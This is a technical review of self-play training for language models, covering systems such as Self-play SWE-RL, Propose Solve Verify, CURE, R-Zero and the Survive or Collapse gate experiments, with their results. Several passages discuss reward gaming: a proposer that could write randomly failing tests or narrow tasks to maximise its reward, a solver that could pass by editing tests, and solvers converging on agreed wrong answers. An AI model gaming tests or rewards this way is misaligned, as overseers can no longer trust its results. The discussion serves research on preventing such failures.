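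Each round starts with training the solver on the current theorems. The proposer then moves from each theorem to a random neighbour. Under the third assumption, a solver that proves a theorem with probability p can prove any neighbour with probability at least p/2, and the system keeps the neighbours that meet this threshold. With p = 0.5, the solver proves a neighbour at least 25 percent of the time, so 16 attempts will find a proof 99 percent of the time. The new proofs become the training data for the next round.

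The fifth assumption determines how fast the solver's knowledge grows. For a simple random walk, it says that every finite group of theorems A satisfies

(edge ends in A) ≤ κ × (edges leaving A)

for some constant κ. In an infinite tree where every theorem has four neighbours, κ = 2 works. In an infinite chain, no constant works, because a block of a thousand neighbouring theorems has 2,000 edge ends but only two edges that leave it. Chen and Li prove that after t rounds, with high probability, the number of theorems the solver can prove is at least

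c × [(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t)

where c depends on the starting theorems. This grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). For the tree with κ = 2, the limit is ε = 0.125. With ε = 0.05, the bound grows by about 18 percent per round and is five times larger after ten rounds.

A large collection of theorems can still be poor, for example if it consists of ever longer arithmetic problems. Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few steps of one the solver can prove. If two solvers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in two separate clusters can reach more new ones. They design a proposer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the graph. Suppose the graph consists of clusters of 100 theorems, all neighbours of one another, and each theorem also has one neighbour in each of four other clusters. A random walk leaves its cluster in about 4 percent of steps,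 while the improved proposer leaves in roughly 80 percent. Their proof that this proposer explores faster covers only a special class of graphs made of such clusters.

The model leaves out much of what happens in real systems. Its proposer doesn't adapt to the current solver, while the proposers in STP and SGS train on the solver's results. The model's proposer moves from one theorem to another, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to conjecture "X implies Z". The assumption about neighbours is also strong, because nobody has a way to list the theorems a solver would find about equally hard. The random walk has no target. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a proposer without a target also supplied plenty of theorems that the solver could learn to prove, but those theorems didn't help it prove the ones the researchers had chosen.

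## Self-play on software: injected bugs and verified programs

A theorem written in Lean specifies exactly what the solver has to prove. A model that sets its own programming tasks needs an equivalent specification of what the finished program must do. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's own short program determined the right answer. Two systems from December 2025 get the specification in other ways. Self-play SWE-RL takes it from the tests in existing software projects, and Propose, Solve, Verify has the proposer write it in a formal language.

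### Breaking a program and repairing it

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one 32-billion-parameter model both to put bugs into real software and to repair them. The model starts with a repository (a software project's files) in a sandbox where the project can run. It gets no bug descriptions, list of existing tests or instructions for running them.

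In the proposer's role, the model explores the repository and submits five files:

1. a script that runs a chosen set of the project's tests
2. a list of the test files involved
3. a program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
4. a patch, or set of edits, that introduces the bug
5. a second patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug

The fifth file defines the repair. The solver starts with the buggy code and the weakened tests, and its instructions contain the second patch in reverse. For example, if the proposer removed the code that handles empty input and deleted the test for it, the solver would see the deleted test and have to write code that passes it. The solver gets no English description of the bug, because Wei and colleagues thought the quality of such descriptions would be hard to check automatically.

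Before grading a repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't pass by editing them. It also removes the project's version history from the solver's copy, since the history could contain the correct code.

A bug must pass several checks to be valid. Enough tests must pass on the original code. The bug must change a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of those tests, and the second patch must hide at least some of the failures. The system then restores the changed files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. This last check stops the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant edits, but it also rejects some real bugs, such as one where two faulty files each cause exactly the same failures.

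The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is the share of repair attempts that succeed, typically out of eight, then

proposer's reward = −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts, 0.1 for one it repairs four times, and −0.575 for one it repairs seven times. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so both rewards rank these bugs in the same order, and the average reward again peaks when the true solve rate is about a quarter.

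The system also creates bugs from failed repairs. It applies the solver's faulty edits to the buggy code and gives the result to the solver as a new problem, with the same tests to pass. The solver then has to deal with its own mistake as well as the original bug. Wei and colleagues expected these "higher-order" bugs to resemble the mistakes developers make while writing code, unlike bugs made by deleting code. They stopped after one such step because further steps would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

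### What the model learned from its own bugs

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the 731 harder problems of SWE-bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same repositories with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or curated, and self-play stayed ahead of this version throughout training. Both benchmarks describe problems in English, but the self-play solver's tasks had no English descriptions, so familiarity with the format can't explain the gain. The standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so small differences between versions of the system are less certain.

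How much the solver learned depended on the proposer's instructions for writing bugs. When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the proposer's output collapsed into one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least. Asking the proposer to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the solver had to work out what was missing and rebuild it. Combining this with an instruction to undo selected changes from the project's history worked best.

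Wei and colleagues also trained a repair-only version on valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, with duplicates removed. It did worse than full self-play. They attribute this to the supply of bugs no longer changing with the model, and to the model no longer practising finding tests and breaking code in meaningful ways. The experiment made both changes at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Training only on writing bugs made the model worse at repairs.

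Rewarding the proposer for difficulty worked only slightly better than giving it +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. This is consistent with Absolute Zero, where training the proposer had a small benefit. Wei and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reward, a single noisy number, gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug useful. Even with the simpler reward, the proposer keeps changing because it shares its weights with the solver.

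In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method and got a much smaller gain. They used a different model, with about 30 billion parameters, and only 101 source problems. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7 to 29.1 percent. In a separate diagnostic, the solver made four attempts at each of 63 injected bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3, so 79 percent of the bugs gave GRPO no signal. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once. Using such a model as a teacher, to provide worked repairs and choose the training tasks, raised the score to 31.7 percent. But the system then depends on a better model, which itself scored 38.5 percent.

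### Bugs that teach the wrong lesson

A failing test shows that an edit broke something, but not that a programmer would make that mistake. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, using short Python programs and a 7-billion-parameter model. As ordinary self-play continued, the solver got better at fixing the proposer's bugs but worse at fixing realistic ones, especially those involving human edits. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs from people and language models, mixed them into the solver's training, and gave the proposer a bonus for writing similar ones. The average repair rate was 25.8 percent before training, 29.1 percent with ordinary self-play and 36.1 percent with the reference bugs. Most of the added gain was on errors in model-written code. On bugs that people had put into correct programs, the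 rate rose only from 63.7 to 65.0 percent, a difference of fewer than two of the 127 test problems.

Wei and colleagues describe a more serious problem in theory. A proposer could write a test that fails at random with exactly the probability that maximizes the proposer's reward, leaving the solver unable to affect the result or learn anything. Banning random numbers wouldn't be enough, because the test could compute a pseudo-random result from the text of the solver's code. A proposer could also stick to one narrow skill, such as multiplying long numbers, and adjust their length to keep the solve rate at the level that maximizes its reward. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code and ending the proposer's training before it finds such strategies, whereas self-play in chess or Go aims to find the best strategy.

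### Specifications that cover every input

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses sorting to compare tests with formal specifications. Its three tests require that [1, 2, 3] stays as it is, that an empty list stays empty, and that [3, 2, 2, 1] becomes [1, 2, 2, 3]. A program that reverses the list if its first number is larger than its last, and otherwise leaves it alone, would pass all three tests but fail to sort [1, 3, 2].

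Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, checks a program against a specification for every allowed input. Preconditions state what the inputs may be, and postconditions state what must be true of the output. For sorting, one postcondition is

output[i] ≤ output[j] for all positions i < j

The reversing program violates this condition, so Verus would reject it. To get a correct program accepted, the solver usually has to add proof annotations. The most common are loop invariants, statements that stay true on each pass through a loop. Verus translates the program, annotations and specification into logical conditions and checks them with a separate automatic solver.

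This postcondition is still incomplete. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A full specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Such gaps are easy to overlook. *SpecRL* (2026) contains a specification for finding the largest number in an array, written in Dafny, another language with a built-in verifier. The specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. Since the elements can't be negative, a program that returns their sum also satisfies it, giving 10 for [2, 5, 3]. The version by Wilf and colleagues also requires some element to equal the result, which rules out such a program. In an analysis of 115 failures in Dafny, *Re:Form* (2025) found 60 specifications that were too weak, 51 that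 the verifier couldn't confirm and 4 that were trivial.

### Propose, Solve, Verify

The proposer writes specifications, and the solver writes programs with proofs. Each round works as follows:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool, and Verus checks them.
2. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the verified solutions, with at most one per specification.
3. The proposer reads 12 specifications labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to the solver's success rate. It then writes new ones at requested levels of difficulty.
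4. Verus removes malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool.

The proposer adapts through the examples in its prompt, not through training. The fourth step doesn't test whether a specification is complete or describes a useful program, so weak specifications can enter the pool.

Wilf and colleagues chose rejection sampling over GRPO because Verus sometimes rejects a correct program. Rejection sampling only discards that example, while GRPO could make the model less likely to write that program.

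The solver was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives pass@1 percentages on verified versions of two sets of programming problems. Dafny2Verus is a separate collection of 274 specifications.

| Method | Specifications at the start | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples | – | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Expert iteration | The benchmark's own | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | The benchmark's own | 36.8 | 19.1 |
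| Expert iteration | Dafny2Verus | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | Dafny2Verus | 25.3 | 16.2 |

The abstract of *Propose, Solve, Verify* reports gains of "up to 9.6x". That figure compares self-play's 36.8 percent on MBPP with 3.8 percent for expert iteration, which trained only on the benchmark's 78 specifications and did worse than prompting alone. Self-play scored 5.7 times as high as prompting. With ten attempts per problem, its advantage over expert iteration falls to 2.4 times. Both self-play and expert iteration also trained on the test specifications, though not on human-written solutions. The versions that started from Dafny2Verus are a better test of general ability. In those, self-play scored 2.3 times as high as expert iteration on MBPP and 1.5 times as high on HumanEval.

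Removing verification lowered scores the most. When the solver trained on all its solutions, right or wrong, the average over three benchmarks fell from 43.3 to 27.9 percent. Using the same examples in every proposer prompt lowered the average to 38.7 percent, and leaving out the difficulty labels lowered it to 40.9 percent. The labels controlled difficulty only loosely, since the solver passed 55 percent of its attempts at "easy" specifications and 36 percent at "hard" ones. These experiments compare formal verification only with no verification, so they don't show whether formal verification trains a model better than a good test suite would.

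### Training the test writer too

Another way to strengthen tests is to train a model to write them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests from each problem description. The system runs every program on every new test and on a set of tests known to be correct. The tests known to be correct determine which programs are right, and a program's reward is the number of these tests it passes.

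A new test earns a positive or negative reward:

- If every correct program passes it, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails it, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that all 6 pass and 7 of the 10 wrong programs fail earns +7. A test that all 16 programs pass earns 0, and one that a correct program fails but 4 wrong ones pass earns −4. A simpler reward gave 1 to any test that all the correct programs passed, which encouraged tests that were easy to pass. With that reward, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent under the full reward.

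CURE raised the accuracy of generated tests by an average of 37.8 points for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Coding accuracy rose by 5.3 points with a single attempt, and by 9.0 points when the model wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose one. The method needs correct tests for the training problems but no reference programs.

In CURE, writing easy tests can't raise the coder's reward, because only the known tests count toward it. A model is more likely to write easy tests for its own benefit if those tests grade its programs and it can read a program before testing it. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training separate models to write programs and tests, with opposing rewards. The test writer can read the program to look for weak points, and a reference solution supplies the correct outputs. With 7-billion-parameter models, average coding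 accuracy was 70.7 percent, compared with 70.4 percent for training on existing human-annotated tests. The main benefit is therefore needing fewer human-written tests, but the method still requires a correct program for every problem.

### Tasks with many steps

Some tasks require an agent to act in an environment rather than produce a program, such as finding an object in a simulated house and putting it somewhere, or making changes in several phone apps. The proposer often can't determine from the starting state which goals are possible, and a single check at the end gives no credit for partial progress.

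In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer completes each task before setting it. It explores the environment, announces a goal and carries it out. The system saves the environment's final state and its state at any intermediate points the proposer marks as subtasks. The solver then starts from the same initial state with only a description of the task. It receives a reward of 1 if its final state matches the saved one. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtask states it reached.

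Partial credit gives GRPO something to learn from even when all eight attempts fail. If four attempts complete one of three subtasks and the other four complete none, the rewards are 1/3 and 0, which give advantages of +1 and −1. On AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, subtask rewards reduced the share of late-training attempts that received no reward from 39 to 22 percent.

The proposer gets the highest reward for tasks with a solve rate of one half, plus bonuses for more subtasks and more varied actions. The subtask bonus could encourage pointless steps, but Liu and colleagues found that a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task with subtasks than without them.

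The table gives success rates in percent. ALFWorld is a text-based household environment, and ScienceWorld is a text-based science environment. The models have 4 billion parameters, except on AppWorld, where they have 30 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Self-play with a frozen proposer that writes its own checks | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
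| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Removing the subtasks lowered the AppWorld score to 45.8 percent. A version whose proposer wrote tasks without exploring scored 29.5 percent, little better than the untrained model. Human-written tasks still gave better results than self-play alone, but they are slow to produce. AppWorld's data took five months to create.

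### Coverage, soundness and cost

Wilf and colleagues call a verifier sound if every program it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct program. The table shows whether each kind of check is sound and whether it is complete.

| Check | What it covers | A wrong result can pass if | A right result can fail if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository tests | The cases that the chosen tests run | It breaks something they don't test | A test depends on an irrelevant detail |
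| Model-written tests | The cases the model thinks of | They all miss the error | A test expects the wrong output |
| Formal specification | Every input the preconditions allow | The specification is incomplete | The proof annotations are too weak |
| Saved state | One result from one starting point | The description asks for something else | The solver finishes in another valid way |

Verus is sound only relative to the specification, so a program it accepts can still be wrong if the specification is wrong. It is also incomplete, as any sound general method for analysing programs must be. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes that a correct program with a correct specification can fail verification if its loop invariants are too weak. For rejection sampling, a weak test suite is worse than an incomplete verifier, because it can let wrong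 programs into the training data.

The main drawback of tests is the computation they require. A bug that changes five files needs at least five test runs to check that each file matters, and every attempted repair needs another. Wei and colleagues used 512 H100 GPUs for a standard training run. The main experiment by Wilf and colleagues took about a day on eight smaller GPUs, but its model was less than a tenth of the size and its programs were much shorter, so the comparison doesn't show that checking proofs takes less computation than running tests. Formal specifications are scarce. Many software projects already have tests, while the verified versions of MBPP and HumanEval contain only 78 and 85 problems.

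Developers can use both formal verification and tests. *AxDafny* (2026) verifies programs in Dafny, converts them to Python and runs them on ordinary programming-contest tests with a time limit. The tests can catch faulty programs that pass verification because the specification is incomplete, as well as correct programs that are too slow.

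## Proposer and solver without an outside checker

In most of the self-play systems described so far, a program decided whether the solver had succeeded. When a model invents a word problem in English, there is no known answer for a program to check against. The proposer could supply one, but Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, see no reason to trust it more than the solver's, since both roles usually start from the same model. Instead, they have the solver attempt each question several times and use the most common answer as the label.

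### Rewarding the most common answer

An attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the proposer's problem is to find the average speed of a cyclist who rides up a hill at 10 km/h and back down the same road at 30 km/h. The correct answer is 15 km/h, because the climb takes three times as long as the descent. A tempting wrong answer is 20, the average of the two speeds. If six of eight attempts give 20 and two give 15, the label is 20, so the six wrong attempts earn 1 and the two right ones earn 0.

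In GRPO, each wrong attempt then gets an advantage of +0.58 and each right one gets −1.73. A checker with the correct answer would have given −0.58 and +1.73, so the vote reverses the direction of training. After enough updates like this, all eight attempts give the answer 20. Every advantage is then zero, and nothing in the loop can correct the mistake.

The vote can also be right when most attempts are wrong. If three of the eight attempts give the correct answer, 15, and the other five give five different answers, the label is 15. Majority labels therefore work when a model's wrong answers differ from one another but fail when its attempts share the same mistake, a risk Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

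In "Self-Questioning Language Models", one model acts as both proposer and solver, and it needs only a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems with linear equations. The solver makes four attempts at each question. The proposer earns 1 if two or three attempts share the most common answer, and 0 if all four agree or all four differ. For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction of those tests that its program passes.

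The table gives accuracy in percent for models with 3 billion parameters. Codeforces is a programming-contest site.

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for correct format only | 82.6 ± 7.9 | 55.3 ± 1.5 | – |
| Self-play, proposer not trained | 93.4 ± 2.5 | 56.3 ± 2.3 | 34.3 ± 2.2 |
| Self-play | 94.8 ± 0.9 | 60.0 ± 1.0 | 39.1 ± 1.9 |

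The gain in multiplication is large and mostly real. In algebra, rewarding only the format produced 11 of the 16 points gained. All the trained scores are somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues took the best test score that each run reached in 100 steps.

In one of their samples, from step 20, the proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, dropped the fraction and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts dropped the fraction, the reward would reinforce the error.

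### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained the proposer and solver as two separate copies of one base model. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays frozen. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the proposer earns more the closer the solver comes to an even split.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and the system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
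3. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, with the most common answers as labels.

If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 · |p − ½|

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 0 if all ten agree. The rule excludes questions that are too easy to teach the solver anything, but it also excludes those with the most trustworthy labels. In the cycling example, six of eight is a share of 0.75, so the question would earn the proposer a reward of 0.5 despite its wrong label.

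The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. The OctoThinker models come from further training of Meta's Llama models.

| Starting model | Before training | Proposer not trained | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

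Training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with human labels gave an average score of 50.6, and R-Zero came within a point of that without any supplied problems. R-Zero also raised the model's general reasoning scores, by 4.8 points in the paper's table of general benchmarks. The abstract reports a larger gain of 7.54 points, but that figure matches an average on the R-Zero project page that includes the mathematics score.

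Some of these gains may not depend on the labels, as *Spurious Rewards* found for an older Qwen model. Huang and colleagues report no run with random rewards, but *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes one in a similar system. After initial fine-tuning on the response format, its 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 24.6 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Self-play raised this to 38.3 percent. When the solver's reward was replaced with a coin toss for any answer in the right format, the model still reached 32.2 percent, so more than half of the improvement needed no information about which answers were right. Coin tosses without the format condition reduced accuracy to under 1 percent.

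### Harder questions, worse labels

Huang and colleagues checked the majority labels with stronger models, using GPT-4o on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and a Gemini model on a separate sample over four rounds. They also tested a version in which one model served as both proposer and solver. The table gives label accuracy in percent and the average mathematics score for the 4-billion-parameter model.

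| Round | Labels right (GPT-4o) | Labels right (Gemini) | Mathematics score | One model: labels right (Gemini) | One model: mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

The labels got worse because the questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59 percent of first-round questions correctly but only 47 percent of third-round ones. Voting also improved accuracy less. In the first round, the majority answer was right for 79 percent of questions, compared with 48 percent for single answers from the untrained model that supplied the votes. In the third round, the majority answer was right for 63 percent, compared with 45 percent for single answers from the second-round solver. The solver can learn from this margin,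 because training on labels no more accurate than its own typical answers would not improve it.

Label accuracy doesn't fully explain when a model starts to decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 71 percent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third, when fewer than half of its labels were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes that output less varied and amplifies the model's biases. Other methods that use labels the model makes itself stall at a similar point. In an experiment in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 45.3 to 50.6 percent in three rounds, and further rounds then helped little or made it worse.

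R-Zero filters proposed questions by how much the solver's answers to each one agree. Without this filter, the average score fell from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning and from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics. But a badly posed question can still pass if the solver's answers happen to agree to the right degree.

### Separating the gate from the reward

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Survive or Collapse* whether the stability of self-play depends more on the gate or on the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver on a version of Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output.

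The first was the gate, which was much like Absolute Zero's validity checks. It let a program into the training pool only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When the gate was off, any response the system could parse entered the pool.

The solver's reward came either from the executor, which gave 1 for the true output, or from agreement among the solver's 16 attempts at a task. Under the agreement reward, if k attempts gave the same answer, each of those k attempts earned k/16, whether or not the answer was right.

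The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. The researchers measured success using either the executor's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

They repeated every run in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer variables. A typical expression might add two numbers, take the larger of two or choose between them. Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The language did not appear in the model's earlier training.

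There are eight possible combinations, of which Pu and colleagues ran seven. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out output-prediction problems.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| Executor | Executor | On | 71 | 61 |
| Executor | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Its own claimed output | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
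| Executor | Executor | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Its own claimed output | Executor | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Executor | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
| Its own claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. The runs without the gate also lost accuracy sharply on two other tests, predicting inputs and writing code. Among runs with the gate, the differences between rewards were tiny compared with the effect of the gate. In the small language, each score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains with the gate are modest and the two runs with executor rewards and no gate are indistinguishable from the untrained model.

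### Why agreement works behind the gate

A program that passes the gate has one definite output, so correct attempts agree with each other. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts produce that output and the other 12 make 12 different mistakes. Each correct attempt earns 4/16, or 0.25, and each wrong one earns 1/16, or about 0.06, so training favours the right answer even though most attempts are wrong. In the runs with the gate, agreement and true accuracy stayed close together.

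When a program crashes or has no fixed output, there is no correct answer, so the solver can raise its reward only by giving the same answer every time. According to Pu and colleagues, such tasks eventually earn more reward than valid ones, because agreement is easier to reach when the answer doesn't have to come from the program. Within about 200 steps without the gate, the solver's attempts almost always agreed but were almost always wrong, and the agreement reward exceeded true accuracy by nearly 1.0, the largest possible gap.

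The same collapse happened in the small language, though less completely. Its outputs are never ambiguous and the model had not learned it before, so neither Python's quirks nor the model's prior knowledge of Python can fully explain the collapse.

### Why true outputs weren't enough in Python

The runs that rewarded the solver for matching the executor failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things the solver couldn't know, such as random ordering, the display of decimal numbers or side effects. For example, when a Python program turns a set of words into a list, the order can change from one run to the next. Three words have six possible orders, and the executor stores only the one it produced, so a solver that understands the program perfectly still has to guess. As programs like this filled the pool, the reward no longer reflected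 how well the solver reasoned.

The proposer can't write an ambiguous expression in the small language, so the interpreter serves as the gate. Solvers trained with executor rewards kept their original accuracy without a separate filter.

The proposer's reward may have made the Python collapse worse. Pu and colleagues give the highest reward when all of the solver's attempts fail, whereas Absolute Zero gives 0 for such tasks. The proposer can easily make every attempt fail by writing an unpredictable program. None of the four reward combinations in the experiment could replace the gate, but a better reward might.

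### A proposer that knows the truth

When the solver learned from agreement among its own attempts and the gate was off, the run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs than if it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Their explanation is that a proposer with access to true outputs writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge more easily. The solver therefore reaches full agreement sooner, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the agreed answer is correct.

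The explanation is only partly convincing, because it implies that false agreement develops fastest on clean tasks, while elsewhere the paper describes agreement as easiest on ambiguous tasks. The final scores don't show the effect either. Both Python runs ended near zero, and in the small language the run with the truth-based proposer ended higher, at 38 percent compared with 18. With the gate on, the same proposer and solver rewards led to 67 percent in Python, so a truth-based proposer does no harm once the invalid tasks are gone.

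### How much the gate can leak

Pu and colleagues then let the gate admit a fraction ε of the programs that failed its check, while still admitting every valid one. Both roles used rewards without access to true outputs. The damage appeared in training well before it appeared in test scores:

- At ε = 0.05, the gap between agreement and true accuracy in training jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python problems barely changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent.
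- Between ε = 0.20 and ε = 0.40, accuracy on those problems fell from 65.1 to 0.4 percent.
- A broader average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting value at ε = 0.40, and fell below it only at ε = 0.70.

A developer who watched only the broad average would have missed the collapse at 0.40. These thresholds are the share of failed programs that are admitted, not the share of the training pool that is invalid. If a proposer wrote nine failing programs for every valid one, a 5 percent leak would make 31 percent of the admitted tasks invalid, and a 40 percent leak would make 78 percent invalid.

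The thresholds are also approximate, because results seem to vary between runs. In one test, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 percent. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for a gate that stayed strict. Yet leaking 5 percent from the start had done almost no harm, and there is no obvious reason why a later leak should be worse.

In Rad and colleagues' theory, a noisy checker does harm only when its two error rates add up to more than 1. The leaking gate never rejects a valid program, so its error rates add up to ε, which is at most 1. Pu and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to feedback, because invalid tasks in the pool change what the proposer writes next. However, the theory concerns errors in the reward on a fixed set of problems. In this experiment the reward was agreement, which can be wrong even when the gate makes no errors.

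Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stops improving. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the stored tasks. Loosening the gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

The result does not show that self-play can work without outside checks, because the gate ran every program in a Python executor. The agreement reward never used the true outputs, but it needs each problem to have one definite answer, and the executor guaranteed that. R-Zero has no equivalent check for questions in English. No program can run a word problem twice to see whether it has one definite answer, and R-Zero's own filter depends on the same solver whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

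### Documents that the solver can't see

Another source of outside information is human-written text. The proposer reads a document and writes a question and answer based on it, and the solver has to answer without the document. Because the proposer has information the solver lacks, there is some reason to trust its answer over the solver's, even if the two share all their weights.

Zhang and colleagues gave their proposer passages from a large collection of mathematical web text. GPT-5 mini, used as a reference, agreed with the proposer's answer on 90 percent of the questions where the solver always matched that answer, 73 percent of those where it sometimes did, and 31 percent of those where it did in at most a fifth of its attempts. The researchers trained the solver only on the middle group, because they considered the first too easy and the last probably mislabelled. So even with documents,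 about a quarter of the training labels were wrong, and the system still used the solver's agreement to remove the worst ones.

Removing the passages lowered the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 51.2 to 46.2 percent, but slightly raised the scores of the two smallest models, which have 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two smallest models couldn't understand the passages well enough to write correct answers. In most of the checkpoints they examined, the proposer copied 40 to 50 percent of its questions directly from the text, so people had written much of the curriculum.

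*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the system find its own documents. The user names a field, such as mathematics or medicine, and the model divides it into narrower and narrower topics. New topics above the lowest level must resemble the title of a Wikipedia article, which filters out invented ones. The system searches the web for the lowest-level topics and cleans the pages it retrieves. One model then serves as the proposer, writing eight question-answer pairs from a page, and as the solver, answering each valid question eight times without the page. The proposer's reward is highest when half the solver's answers match its own. The system also returns more often to topics that have recently produced questions with three to five matches in eight attempts.

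The table compares WIST with R-Zero and with SPICE, a similar method that takes its documents from a curated collection. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | WIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.3 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.1 | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 13.2 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 24.5 |
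| OctoThinker-8B | 22.9 | 30.6 | 31.4 | 32.6 |

WIST beat R-Zero by 1.2 to 2.5 points, a small share of the total improvement over the untrained models. That total is uncertain because it depends on how the researchers tested the starting model, so the comparison between trained models is more informative. Li and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 75.9 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, while Huang and colleagues report 87.8 percent. On the smallest model, WIST did worse than SPICE, a result that Li and colleagues attribute to noisy web pages.

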